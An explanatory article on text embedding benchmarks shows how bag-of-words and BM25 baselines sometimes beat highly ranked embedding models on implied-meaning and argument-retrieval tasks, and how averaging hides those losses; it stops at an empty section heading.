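# Word cues and understanding in benchmark results: why highly ranked models can score below a bag-of-words baseline

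## What a benchmark score, an embedding and a bag of tokens are

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. In language processing, a benchmark usually combines many tasks, each named after an ability, such as detecting sarcasm, judging whether two sentences mean the same, or finding the document that answers a query. A high score can mislead readers, who tend to take it as evidence of the named ability, because a system can often find the right answer from the individual words of a text while ignoring how they fit together. Researchers can check for this by giving the same task to a method that only counts words. Models with strong benchmark averages sometimes score below this method. In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen models with word counts and found this on some tasks about implied meaning.

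### From single items to a rank

The smallest unit of a benchmark is an item, which is a text or a pair of texts with a label that counts as the correct answer. A task is a dataset of items plus the code that evaluates a model on it. A metric turns the model's answers into one number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right, so 150 correct answers out of 200 give an accuracy of 75%.

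The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) collected 58 datasets covering 112 languages, sorted them into eight task types and ran 33 models on them. One task type, matching sentences with their translations, needs two languages, and the other seven make up the English part. The table lists these seven with the original paper's results for ST5-XL, which its developers geared towards judging sentence similarity, and SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, which is geared towards search.

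| Task type | Main metric | English datasets | ST5-XL | SGPT-5.8B-msmarco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy | 12 | 72.84 | 68.13 |
| Clustering | V-measure (fit between groups and labels) | 11 | 42.34 | 40.35 |
| Pair classification | Average precision (how far true pairs rank ahead of false ones) | 3 | 86.06 | 82.00 |
| Reranking | Mean average precision | 4 | 54.71 | 56.56 |
| Retrieval | nDCG@10 (how high relevant documents stand in the first ten results) | 15 | 38.47 | 50.25 |
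| Semantic textual similarity | Spearman correlation (agreement with the order of human ratings) | 10 | 81.66 | 78.10 |
| Summarization | Spearman correlation | 1 | 29.91 | 24.75 |

ST5-XL scores higher than SGPT-5.8B-msmarco on five of the seven task types. But SGPT has the higher average over the 56 datasets, 58.81 against 57.87, because 15 of the datasets are for retrieval, where SGPT leads by almost twelve points. Averaging within each type and then across the types reduces retrieval's weight from more than a quarter to a seventh and puts ST5-XL ahead, 58.00 to 57.16. The current English version of MTEB, with 41 datasets, reports both kinds of average. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) calls them Mean (Task) and Mean (Task Type), and adds that averaging over tasks with different metrics makes the final score less suitable for significance testing.

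*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the much larger multilingual successor to MTEB with over 500 tasks, ranks models by Borda count, a method from elections, instead of by average score. On each task, the models are ordered from best to worst. A model gets more points for a higher place, and its total across tasks determines its overall rank. Only the order on each task counts, so a narrow win adds as many points as a wide one. In a comparison of twelve models on 132 multilingual tasks, the model in sixth place has a lower average score (52.0) than the model in seventh (55.5).

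MTEB is still the usual benchmark for embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard, and *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) uses seven of its eight task types.

### Two ways to turn a text into numbers

A bag of tokens (or bag of words) records which word pieces occur in a text and how often, and discards their order. Take "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". With one column for each word, the counts are:

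| | bit | dog | man | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog bit the man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the man bit the dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both sentences become the list (1, 1, 1, 2), so no computation on that list can recover who bit whom. In practice the list is much longer. Sun and colleagues split texts with the tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Its vocabulary has about 30,000 word pieces, so each text becomes a list of about 30,000 counts, nearly all of them zero.

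An embedding is also a list of numbers, but it is shorter, a trained model computes it, and no single position stands for a particular word. The embeddings compared by Muennighoff and colleagues took between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes each, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four bytes per number. Training pushes the model to produce similar lists for texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase.

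The usual measure of similarity between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, if one treats each list as an arrow from the origin:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| · |v|)

where |u| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose three texts had the two-number embeddings u = (3, 4), v = (4, 3) and w = (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. For u and v the formula gives (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For u and w it gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, a right angle. Doubling u to (6, 8) changes neither result, since only direction matters.

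Cosine similarity can also be computed on word counts, but it then fails in two opposite ways. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a cosine of exactly 1, although they describe different events. "The dog bit the man" and "a hound nipped the fellow" describe much the same event, but they share only the word "the", so their cosine is 2 / (√7 · √5), or about 0.34. A good embedding should give the first pair a lower cosine and the second pair a higher one.

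Whether an embedding reflects word order depends on how the model builds it. Older methods such as GloVe (2014) store one fixed vector per word, and the embedding of a text is the average of its words' vectors. This helps with "hound" and "dog", which get similar vectors, but the average is the same whatever the word order. Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) use this construction as their bag-of-words baseline in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* and point out that the summation destroys all structural information, including word order. Most recent models are transformers, neural networks that adjust each word's vector to the words around it before any averaging. Their embeddings of the two biting sentences will generally differ, but the difference may be small or may not be one that a classifier can detect.

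Sensitivity to context also doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score. In the MTEB results, GloVe has an average score of 41.97 over the English datasets. BERT, a transformer, scores 38.33 when its word vectors are averaged without further training. BERT scores higher than GloVe on classification (61.66 against 57.29) but much lower on retrieval (10.59 against 21.62).

### From numbers to a label

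To classify texts, one trains a probe: a simple classifier that takes the finished embedding, or the finished word counts, as its input. The model that produced the embedding stays as it is. The usual probe is logistic regression. For a yes-or-no label it multiplies each number xᵢ in the list by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

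Training means finding weights that give high probabilities to the right labels on a set of examples. With a bag of tokens, each weight belongs to one word piece, so a person can read the weights. A probe for positive film reviews might have a weight of 2 for "great", −1.5 for "dull" and zero for everything else, with b = 0. The text "great cast, dull plot" then gets z = 0.5, which gives it a 62% probability of being positive. The two biting sentences, however, get the same z whatever the weights are. A probe for whether the man is the victim therefore gives the same answer for both sentences and gets exactly one right, so its accuracy over any number of such pairs is 50%.

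In MTEB's classification tasks, as Muennighoff and colleagues describe them, the model embeds a training set and a test set, logistic regression learns from the training embeddings for at most 100 iterations, and the main result is accuracy on the test set. Enevoldsen and colleagues put the training set at 8 to 16 examples per label, or 16 to 32 texts on a two-label task, and say the whole process is repeated ten times. *The Scandinavian Embedding Benchmarks* (2024), a sister project, uses 16 examples per label, repeats the draw ten times and reports the mean accuracy.

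The bag-of-tokens probe learns nothing about a word that appears in none of the 32 training texts, and with standard training that word's weight stays at zero. A probe on embeddings has an advantage because an unseen word can still move the embedding in a direction that occurred in training. That advantage should shrink with thousands of training texts. The difference between the two scores therefore depends partly on the size of the training set, and the comparison is fair only if both probes learn from the same examples.

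### BM25

Search has its own word-counting method, and it needs no training at all. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. A rare word counts for more than a common one, repeating a word helps less and less, and a long document gets less credit for the same matches, since it contains more words of every kind. Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for the Okapi search system at City University, London. A common form is:

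score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · L / A) )

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, L is the length of d, A is the average document length, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The constant k sets how quickly the score gain from repeating a word levels off, and b sets how strongly document length affects the score. Typical values are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

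Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 contain "dog" and 10 contain "bite". The rarity weights are then about 2.30 and 4.56. For the query "dog bite", a document of average length with "dog" twice and "bite" once scores 2.30 × 1.375 + 4.56 × 1, or about 7.7. A document twice as long with the same counts scores about 5.7. Word order doesn't affect the score, so a document in which the man bites the dog scores the same as one in which the dog bites the man, if the counts and lengths agree. BM25 in this form also doesn't match synonyms, so a document that uses "hound" and "nip" instead of the query words scores zero.

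### Two floors

A benchmark score is hard to interpret on its own. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had people do the same tasks as embedding models on 16 MTEB datasets. People averaged 77.6, and the best of thirteen models averaged 80.1. On an emotion classification task, the human annotators reached only 45.8% accuracy, with no more than fair agreement among themselves. The human scores are rough because they rest on one or two annotators and at most about 50 items per dataset. Still, 100% is clearly not a realistic ceiling on some tasks.

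The lower end is easier because it follows from the labels alone. For example, a task might have 75% of its items labelled "no" and 25% labelled "yes".

The chance floor is the expected score from guessing at random in those same proportions. Such a guesser says "no" three times in four and is right on three quarters of those guesses, and says "yes" one time in four and is right on a quarter of those, so the expected score is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, or 62.5%. In general, the chance floor is the sum of the squared label shares. Sun and colleagues use this kind of guessing as their random baseline so that uneven label shares do not make a model look better than it is.

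The majority floor is the score from always giving the most common label, which is 75% here. It is never lower than the chance floor, and the two are equal only when all labels are equally common. Evans and colleagues balanced their two labels, so both floors are 50% on their test sets. On the lopsided task, a model with 70% accuracy scores 7.5 points above random guessing but 5 points below a program that always answers "no".

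These percentages apply only to accuracy. Random guessing gives an expected Spearman correlation of about zero and a score close to zero on retrieval from a large collection. A score of 60 is therefore about 60 points above chance on a similarity task but only about 10 points above chance on two-label classification, yet a benchmark average treats the two scores as equal.

### Cues, implied meaning and validity

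Both floors ignore the text, so a model can score well above them by relying on a surface cue, a feature of the wording or format that predicts the right answer without the ability the task is meant to test. Evans and colleagues encountered this problem when they built a test of whether one logical formula follows from another. If one simply samples pairs of formulas and checks them, the true pairs differ from the false ones in features such as how often a symbol appears, and a model can learn those differences without any logic. They therefore picked formulas in groups of four, with every formula appearing once in a true pair and once in a false one, so that knowing which formula is present doesn't help predict the answer.

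MMTEB ran two models on every new task and re-examined any task where the scores were within 2% of random guessing, nearly perfect, or roughly the same for both models. This is a sensible way to catch broken data, but it includes no word-counting baseline, so a task on which word counts alone score 80% could still pass.

One would expect word counts to do worst on implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating them. "I ate some of the cake" suggests that some cake is left, though the sentence would also be true if I had eaten it all. Sun and colleagues give the example "Bart managed to pass the test", which suggests that his success was unexpected.

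Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s for tests of people. An implicature task has low construct validity if "some" and "managed" appear far more often in items with one label than in the others, because a probe on word counts could score well without inferring what any speaker meant.

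## Fourteen embedding models compared with word counts, task by task

The comparison comes from a position paper by Sun and colleagues, four computer scientists in Singapore and Shenzhen. They first posted it in June 2025 as *Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning*, and it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers train and test embeddings for shared topics and wording, and neglect what people mean without saying it. They ran the comparison as a pilot study to support this argument.

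### The datasets

The paper sorts implied meaning into three levels. At the level of the utterance, a remark can suggest something or take it for granted, which linguists call presupposition. "Sam quit smoking" and "Did Sam quit smoking?" both presuppose that Sam used to smoke. At the level of the speaker, wording can reveal a stance, such as support for a politician. At the level of society, it can reveal a political leaning or prejudice against a group.

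Seven datasets cover these levels, divided into 26 tasks. P-Stance supplies three tasks for the speaker level: deciding whether a text favours or opposes Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. The other three non-PUB datasets belong to the society level. The Implicit Hate Speech data has three tasks: identifying whether a tweet is hateful, what kind of hate it expresses and whom it targets. According to *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025), the tweets date from 2015 to 2017 and come from accounts of US extremist groups. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) adds five yes-or-no tasks on social media posts, such as whether the writer meant to offend. The third dataset has one task, classifying news articles by political ideology.

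The remaining fourteen tasks, all at the utterance level, make up the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark (PUB). Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what people mean. Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues built the benchmark to test generative models, which write text, and made every task multiple choice (*PUB*, 2024). They wrote about 6,100 of its roughly 28,000 items and adapted the rest from six existing datasets. Tasks 1 to 10 concern implicature, Tasks 11 and 12 presupposition, and Tasks 13 and 14 reference, meaning whom or what an expression picks out. Sun and colleagues count these groups as three of their seven datasets.

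The table lists the fourteen tasks with the accuracies from the pilot study, in percent.

| PUB task | What the system has to decide | Random | Bag of tokens | Best of 14 models | Models below bag of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether an answer is direct or indirect | 48.0 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 2 |
| 2 | Whether an indirect answer means yes, no or something else | 49.2 | 69.4 | 89.3 | 0 |
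| 3 | The same, with the implied meaning written out | 52.9 | 78.2 | 88.6 | 0 |
| 4 | What the last answer in a conversation implies | 24.9 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 0 |
| 5 | Whether a reply agrees with a figurative remark | 50.0 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 6 | Whether a figurative reply is sincere or sarcastic | 51.0 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 0 |
| 7 | What a figure of speech means | 49.2 | 50.4 | 88.6 | 0 |
| 8 | The same, with a hint about the right reading | 47.1 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 0 |
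| 9 | The same, with a hint about the wrong reading | 49.7 | 32.7 | 62.9 | 0 |
| 10 | Whether one sentence follows from another when implicature is involved | 62.9 | 86.0 | 96.2 | 9 |
| 11 | The same for presuppositions | 36.4 | 66.9 | 91.4 | 3 |
| 12 | Whether a conversation takes a given assumption for granted | 71.7 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 3 |
| 13 | Whom or what words like "you" and "here" refer to | 56.0 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 0 |
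| 14 | What a stand-in expression refers to, such as "the chisel" for a sculptor | 21.7 | 31.9 | 66.7 | 0 |

PUB had already suggested that word overlap was helping the generative models. Replacing the Task 8 hint with the Task 9 hint, which shares fewer words with the correct answer, lowered the models' accuracy by about 20 points on average but changed people's accuracy by only about one point.

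### How an embedding takes a multiple-choice test

An embedding model outputs only a list of numbers and can't pick option A or B, so Sun and colleagues recast the tasks in three forms.

Twenty of the 26 became classification tasks under MTEB's procedure, in which a probe learns from labelled examples. Task 5 became a pair task, in which the system computes the cosine between two texts and answers "agrees" if it exceeds a threshold. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) describes MTEB's convention as using the threshold that works best on the test items themselves. Even a useless similarity score can end up slightly above 50% that way, so the 51.0 for word counts on Task 5 is not evidence that they can do the task.

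The other five (Tasks 4, 7, 8, 9 and 14) are zero-shot, so they involve no training on labelled examples. The model embeds the text and question together, embeds each answer option separately, and the option with the highest cosine similarity to the text and question is chosen. With word counts, this means choosing the option that shares the most words with the question, adjusted for length.

The baseline can learn which words go with which label in the classification tasks but not in the zero-shot tasks, and its scores differ accordingly. On four of the five zero-shot tasks, it scores either less than eleven points above random guessing or well below it. The exception is Task 8, where the hint supplies the matching words. Trained models lose to word counts only on tasks with a probe.

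Eight of the fourteen models are encoders, transformers designed to process text rather than generate it, with 23 million to 435 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network). Three started as generative models with over seven billion parameters, and their developers retrained them to produce embeddings. Jasper has two billion parameters and also handles images. OpenAI sells the other two and doesn't disclose their size.

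Sun and colleagues ran the open models at their default settings, without tuning or task-specific prompts. This treats all models alike, but it may understate how well some of them perform. The developers of E5-Mistral and GTE-Qwen, for example, trained them on text preceded by a short description of the task.

### The averages

The next table orders the models by their average over the seven datasets. The last column gives the number of tasks, out of 26, on which each model scores below the bag of tokens.

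| Model | Parameters | Average | Task 1 | Task 10 | Tasks below bag of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 44.8 | 48.0 | 62.9 | – |
| Bag of tokens | – | 62.2 | 81.2 | 86.0 | – |
| S-BERT | 23 million | 64.8 | 82.0 | 79.0 | 6 |
| GIST-Small | 33 million | 67.0 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 4 |
| BGE-Base | 109 million | 67.1 | 83.0 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Angle | 335 million | 67.9 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 2 |
| BGE-Large | 335 million | 68.0 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 2 |
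| MXBAI-Large | 335 million | 68.2 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 2 |
| GIST-Large | 335 million | 69.3 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 2 |
| Stella | 435 million | 69.8 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 2 |
| OpenAI-Small | undisclosed | 71.5 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 1 |
| Jasper | 2.0 billion | 72.9 | 97.8 | 81.9 | 1 |
| Linq-Mistral | 7.1 billion | 73.5 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 2 |
| E5-Mistral | 7.1 billion | 74.9 | 97.2 | 85.0 | 1 |
| OpenAI-Large | undisclosed | 75.0 | 99.6 | 83.1 | 1 |
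| GTE-Qwen | 7.6 billion | 75.2 | 100.0 | 89.8 | 0 |

Every model beats word counts on average. S-BERT scores only 2.6 points above this baseline, while GTE-Qwen, the best model, scores 13.0 above it. Word counts score 17.4 points above random guessing, so they achieve more than half of GTE-Qwen's lead over guessing even though they can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

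The gains vary a lot between datasets. On political bias, word counts reach 41.6 and E5-Mistral 71.5, a gain of almost 30 points. On SBIC, word counts reach 80.7 and the best model, OpenAI-Large, reaches 85.4. Two small encoders score below the baseline on whole datasets. S-BERT does so on presupposition and stance, and Angle scores a tenth of a point below the baseline on implicit hate speech.

A chart in the paper shows that top models' gains are clearly larger on MTEB's classification tasks than on the seven datasets, though the paper gives no exact figures for the MTEB gains. Sun and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the models capture surface meaning much better than implied meaning. But gains are also small when word cues are strong, or when the labels are so disputable that no system can score far above 85%. Both are plausible for judgements of offensiveness and could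 explain part of the difference.

### Task 1 and Task 10

Each item in Task 1 has a situation, a question and an answer, which is either direct or indirect. If someone asks whether you have made dinner plans and you mention a reservation at a French restaurant, your answer is indirect. PUB has 2,500 such items, half of them direct, so guessing scores about 50%. GTE-Qwen gets every test item right, and eight other models score above 95%. The bag of tokens scores 81.2%. GIST-Small (74.8%) and GIST-Large (79.6%) fall below it, and S-BERT beats it by less than a point. Sun and colleagues interpret the near-perfect scores as a sign that surface features can reveal the correct label.

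The most striking result is on Task 10, where word counts score 86.0 and nine of the fourteen models score lower. Those nine include OpenAI-Large and E5-Mistral, which have the second- and third-best averages in the study. The task uses natural language inference, a standard exercise in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the inferences here hold only by implicature, such as the step from "some" to "not all".

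The random baseline suggests that these models do even worse than they appear to. A random score of about 62.9% is what we would expect if three quarters of the items had the same label. In that case, always choosing that label would score about 75%, and six of the nine models would be only slightly better, at 77.6% to 79.0%.

Model size doesn't explain which models score highest. Linq-Mistral and E5-Mistral both build on the generative model Mistral 7B and have the same number of parameters, yet they score 96.2 and 85.0. MXBAI-Large and BGE-Large are also the same size, but MXBAI-Large scores about ten points higher on both Tasks 1 and 10. Stella, with 435 million parameters, scores higher than both OpenAI models on Task 10.

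It is also unclear how closely Task 10's labels match what ordinary readers would infer. Sravanthi and colleagues had three people answer 100 items from each task and measured their agreement with the official labels by the phi coefficient, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. Agreement was 0.83 on Task 1 and 0.94 on Task 6, but only 0.40 on Task 10. The evaluators were fluent English speakers with technical degrees, not linguists, and they saw no labelled examples. A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a labelling convention that the evaluators had to guess. This may partly explain high scores on Task 10, for both word counts and embeddings.

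The fourteen models and 26 tasks give 364 comparisons, and the model scores lower than word counts in 31 of them, spread over ten tasks. Eleven of these losses are smaller than one point, which is weak evidence of a real difference because the paper's tables give single scores without error ranges. Eight losses exceed five points, and six of those are on Task 10. GTE-Qwen is the only model that beats word counts on every task.

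### What Sun and colleagues conclude

According to the paper's abstract, even state-of-the-art embeddings achieve "only marginal improvements" over simple word-based baselines on implied meaning. That is fair for the small encoders, whose average gains range from 2.6 to 7.6 points, but harder to defend for the six other models, which include the strongest in the study and gain 9.3 to 13.0 points.

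The results better support a narrower conclusion, that models which do well on ordinary benchmarks don't reliably do well on tasks about implied meaning. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models rank lower on MTEB than several rivals but do well on these tasks. The best model also changes with the level. Linq-Mistral leads on all three PUB groups, OpenAI-Large on stance, hate speech and social bias, and E5-Mistral on political bias. For Task 10, Sun and colleagues suggest that word-based shortcuts can outperform an embedding that fails to encode the relevant inference.

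They also single out Task 4, recovering what an answer implies, as hard for every model, and call the gains of GTE-Qwen and OpenAI-Large there modest. But those gains are 14.3 and 21.5 points, more than the same two models gain on average. The absolute scores on Task 4 are low, with the best model getting 56.0 when choosing among four options.

The paper attributes the weaknesses to the training data. Developers mostly train embeddings on search queries with matching documents, pairs of similar sentences, and inference pairs, and few of these examples depend on an unstated intention or attitude. The paper proposes training on more varied texts, building benchmarks that test implied meaning directly, and treating implied meaning as a goal of its own when designing models.

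Sun and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that surface meaning is enough for many uses of embeddings, such as search, recommendation and clustering, so capturing deeper meaning would add complexity without a clear benefit. The other is that implied meaning is a job for generative models, which are built to reason about context, while embeddings are meant to be general and use little compute.

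The paper answers the first objection with its main argument, which is that developers use off-the-shelf embeddings in many systems, and some of those uses depend on implied meaning. One such use is searching for documents that share a stance or a political framing, which current benchmarks barely test. This argument seems right, but it establishes a need only for such uses. Someone who searches product manuals loses little if the embedding misses sarcasm. In response to the second objection, the paper proposes having generative models write examples of implicature, presupposition and stance to train embeddings on.

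The cost figures in *The Embedder's Dilemma* give that approach some support. El Assadi and colleagues compared ten generative models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks drawn from MTEB. The best generative model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 and the best embedding model 77.2, but running the tasks once cost $154 with Gemini and 11 cents with the embedding model. The generative model was clearly better at search that requires reasoning, and the embedding models were better at classification, where they had labelled examples and the generative models had none. None of the tasks specifically targets implied meaning, so the study doesn't settle which kind of model should handle it.

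Some evidence also suggests that targeted training can improve embeddings. Cheremetiev and colleagues retrained four embedding models, including versions of Stella and Jasper, to detect implicit hate speech. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the models beat earlier specialised detectors by at most 1.1 points of F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On datasets the models hadn't trained on, the margin was as high as 20.35 points. A detector that had only memorised one dataset's vocabulary would be unlikely to transfer so well. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2026) proposes giving each sentence two embeddings, one for its explicit meaning and one for its implicit meaning.

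### Newer embedding models

All fourteen models date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones have since appeared. *The Embedder's Dilemma* ranks GTE-Qwen2-7B, which had the best average in the pilot study, tenth among the embedding models with 73.1 points, about four behind the leader. The newer models seem to have no published scores on the 26 tasks, so it is unclear whether they would still score below word counts on Task 10. Two other studies test newer models for related weaknesses.

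*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared five commercial embedding models, including Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Cohere's embed-v4.0, with four older measures of text similarity. All five models had higher overall scores than any of the older measures. On one of the test's five parts, however, the best embedding model scored 0.794, while Jaccard similarity scored 0.905. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

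A measure scores well on that part if similarity falls in proportion to the passages that testers delete or the irrelevant ones they insert. A count of shared words does this almost by definition, so the result has little to do with understanding. A second, more informative part tests whether a typo or a synonym lowers similarity less than a negation or a changed fact does, with a summary of the text falling in between. BM25 got this order right in 28.3% of cases, more often than four of the five embeddings. The best embedding got it right in 31.9%.

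For *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model reword, shorten, lengthen or translate the texts of existing benchmarks. They then ran sixteen open models, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on the altered texts. On English datasets, scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or by 4.6 without the translations. Human raters gave the altered texts 4.1 out of 5 for making the intended change while keeping the meaning, so the drop isn't mainly due to garbled texts, and the newer models also depend to some extent on exact wording. Larger versions of the same model scored higher overall, but the gap between original and altered texts stayed at around five points in most cases.

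## How an average hides a task on which the model loses

All fourteen models in the pilot study beat the word-count baseline on average, but thirteen of them score below it on at least one task. The average hides these losses because a large gain on one task can offset losses on several others.

### The mean gain

A model's gain over baseline on a task is its score minus the baseline's score on the same task. If sₜ is the model's score on task t and bₜ the baseline's, the mean gain over n tasks is:

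mean gain = (1/n) · Σ (sₜ − bₜ) = mean score − mean baseline score

A model can score below the baseline on as many as n − 1 of n tasks and still have a positive mean gain, as long as its gains add up to more than its losses. For example, a model that gains 20 points over the baseline on one task and loses 2 points on each of nine others has a mean gain of (20 − 18) / 10 = 0.2 points, although it scores below the baseline on nine of the ten tasks.

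OpenAI-Large's results on the ten implicature tasks are a milder case. The scores come from Sun and colleagues.

| Task | OpenAI-Large | Bag of tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 81.2 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 78.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 50.8 | 29.3 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 51.0 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 55.5 | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| 7 | 83.9 | 50.4 | 33.5 |
| 8 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 17.1 |
| 9 | 58.4 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
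| 10 | 83.1 | 86.0 | −2.9 |

The gains add up to 195.0, so the mean gain is 19.5 points. This mean does not show that the model loses on Task 10.

The overall average dilutes the loss further. The study averages the tasks within each dataset and then averages the seven datasets, so each implicature task has a weight of only 1/70. The loss on Task 10 therefore lowers OpenAI-Large's overall mean gain by 0.04 points. The political bias dataset has a single task, which has a weight of 1/7, so the model's gain of 24.7 points on that task adds 3.5 points.

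The mean can also overstate a model's ability when the baseline does badly. Task 6, on sarcasm, accounts for 43 of the 195 points of total gain because its wording points to the wrong answer and the baseline scores only 12.5%. Without this task, the mean gain is 16.9. OpenAI-Large's largest gain therefore comes from a task on which it scores only 55.5%, close to the 51.0% from random guessing. Task 9 has a milder version of this problem, with a baseline of 32.7%, also well below guessing. Measuring each gain from the baseline or random guessing, whichever is higher, reduces the gains on these two tasks to 4.5 and 8.7, and the mean gain from 19.5 to about 14.

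### Touché-2020, a search task where BM25 wins

BEIR is a collection of 18 search datasets from 2021 that tests how well search models work on material they weren't trained for, such as medical papers, financial questions and factual claims. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) ran 33 search systems on the 14 publicly available datasets, without tuning any system to a dataset. The table compares BM25 with the smallest version of Qwen3 Embedding, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The scores are nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1.

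| Dataset | Queries | BM25 | Qwen3 (0.6B) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 1,406 | 0.397 | 0.675 | 0.278 |
| FEVER | 6,666 | 0.651 | 0.878 | 0.227 |
| Climate-FEVER | 1,535 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.217 |
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 0.305 | 0.514 | 0.209 |
| FiQA | 648 | 0.236 | 0.430 | 0.194 |
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 0.595 | 0.742 | 0.147 |
| CQADupStack | 13,145 | 0.302 | 0.443 | 0.141 |
| SCIDOCS | 1,000 | 0.149 | 0.229 | 0.080 |
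| DBPedia | 400 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.063 |
| NFCorpus | 323 | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.039 |
| Quora | 10,000 | 0.789 | 0.821 | 0.032 |
| SciFact | 300 | 0.679 | 0.697 | 0.018 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.633 | 0.614 | −0.019 |
| Touché-2020 | 49 | 0.442 | 0.238 | −0.204 |
| Mean | | 0.427 | 0.529 | 0.102 |

On Touché-2020, Qwen3's score is just over half of BM25's. Leaving that dataset out would raise the mean gain only from 0.102 to 0.125, so a reader could hardly detect the loss from the average.

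Larger models also lose to BM25 on Touché-2020. NV-Embed-v2, which has the highest BEIR average of all 33 systems (0.612), beats BM25 on the other 13 datasets but scores 0.362 on this one. None of the 24 systems with a clearly higher average than BM25 beats it on Touché-2020. The two that come closest, at 0.422 and 0.409, use a language model to add text to the queries or the documents and then search with BM25.

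The task in Touché-2020 is to retrieve arguments on debated questions, such as "Should bottled water be banned?" The collection holds 382,545 arguments from online debating sites. Each has a title that states a conclusion and a body that is supposed to give reasons. People judged 2,214 documents as non-relevant, relevant or highly relevant, and unjudged documents count as non-relevant in the score.

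Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020*, examined whether the dataset caused such losses. They found that about a fifth of its texts are shorter than 20 words and that many of these contain no argument. For the query on whether to privatise social security, one neural model's top result had a fitting title, but its body was the single word "Pass". For TAS-B, the weakest of the five neural models tested, 51.6% of the top ten results were shorter than 20 words and either non-relevant or unjudged, compared with 0.8% for BM25.

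The second fault is that more than half of every system's top ten results had never been judged. The original judges saw only results from systems entered in a 2020 competition, and those systems mostly worked by matching words. A neural model that found good arguments outside those results got no credit for them.

Thakur and colleagues removed the titles and the very short arguments, then hired people with debating experience to judge 1,064 more documents. The judges rated 827 of them relevant or highly relevant.

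| System | Original data | After cleaning | With new judgments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

The repairs raised every system's score a lot, but BM25 stayed ahead. TAS-B's deficit halved, from 0.205 to 0.103, and Contriever's shrank by about a sixth. The deficits of CITADEL+ and SPLADEv2 grew because BM25 gained more than they did. So the faults in the data explain part of the loss for some models and none of it for others. The new judgments are also somewhat subjective, with only modest agreement between judges (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

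The study predates Qwen3 Embedding, so it is unclear how much of that model's deficit would remain after the same repairs. The BM25 baseline also varies, from 0.367 on the original data here to 0.442 in Velev and Spitz's evaluation. Velev and Spitz merged title and body into one text, whereas Thakur and colleagues indexed them separately, and Velev and Spitz point out that this choice changes BM25's results. Qwen3's 0.238 is lower than both scores.

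### Alternatives to the mean

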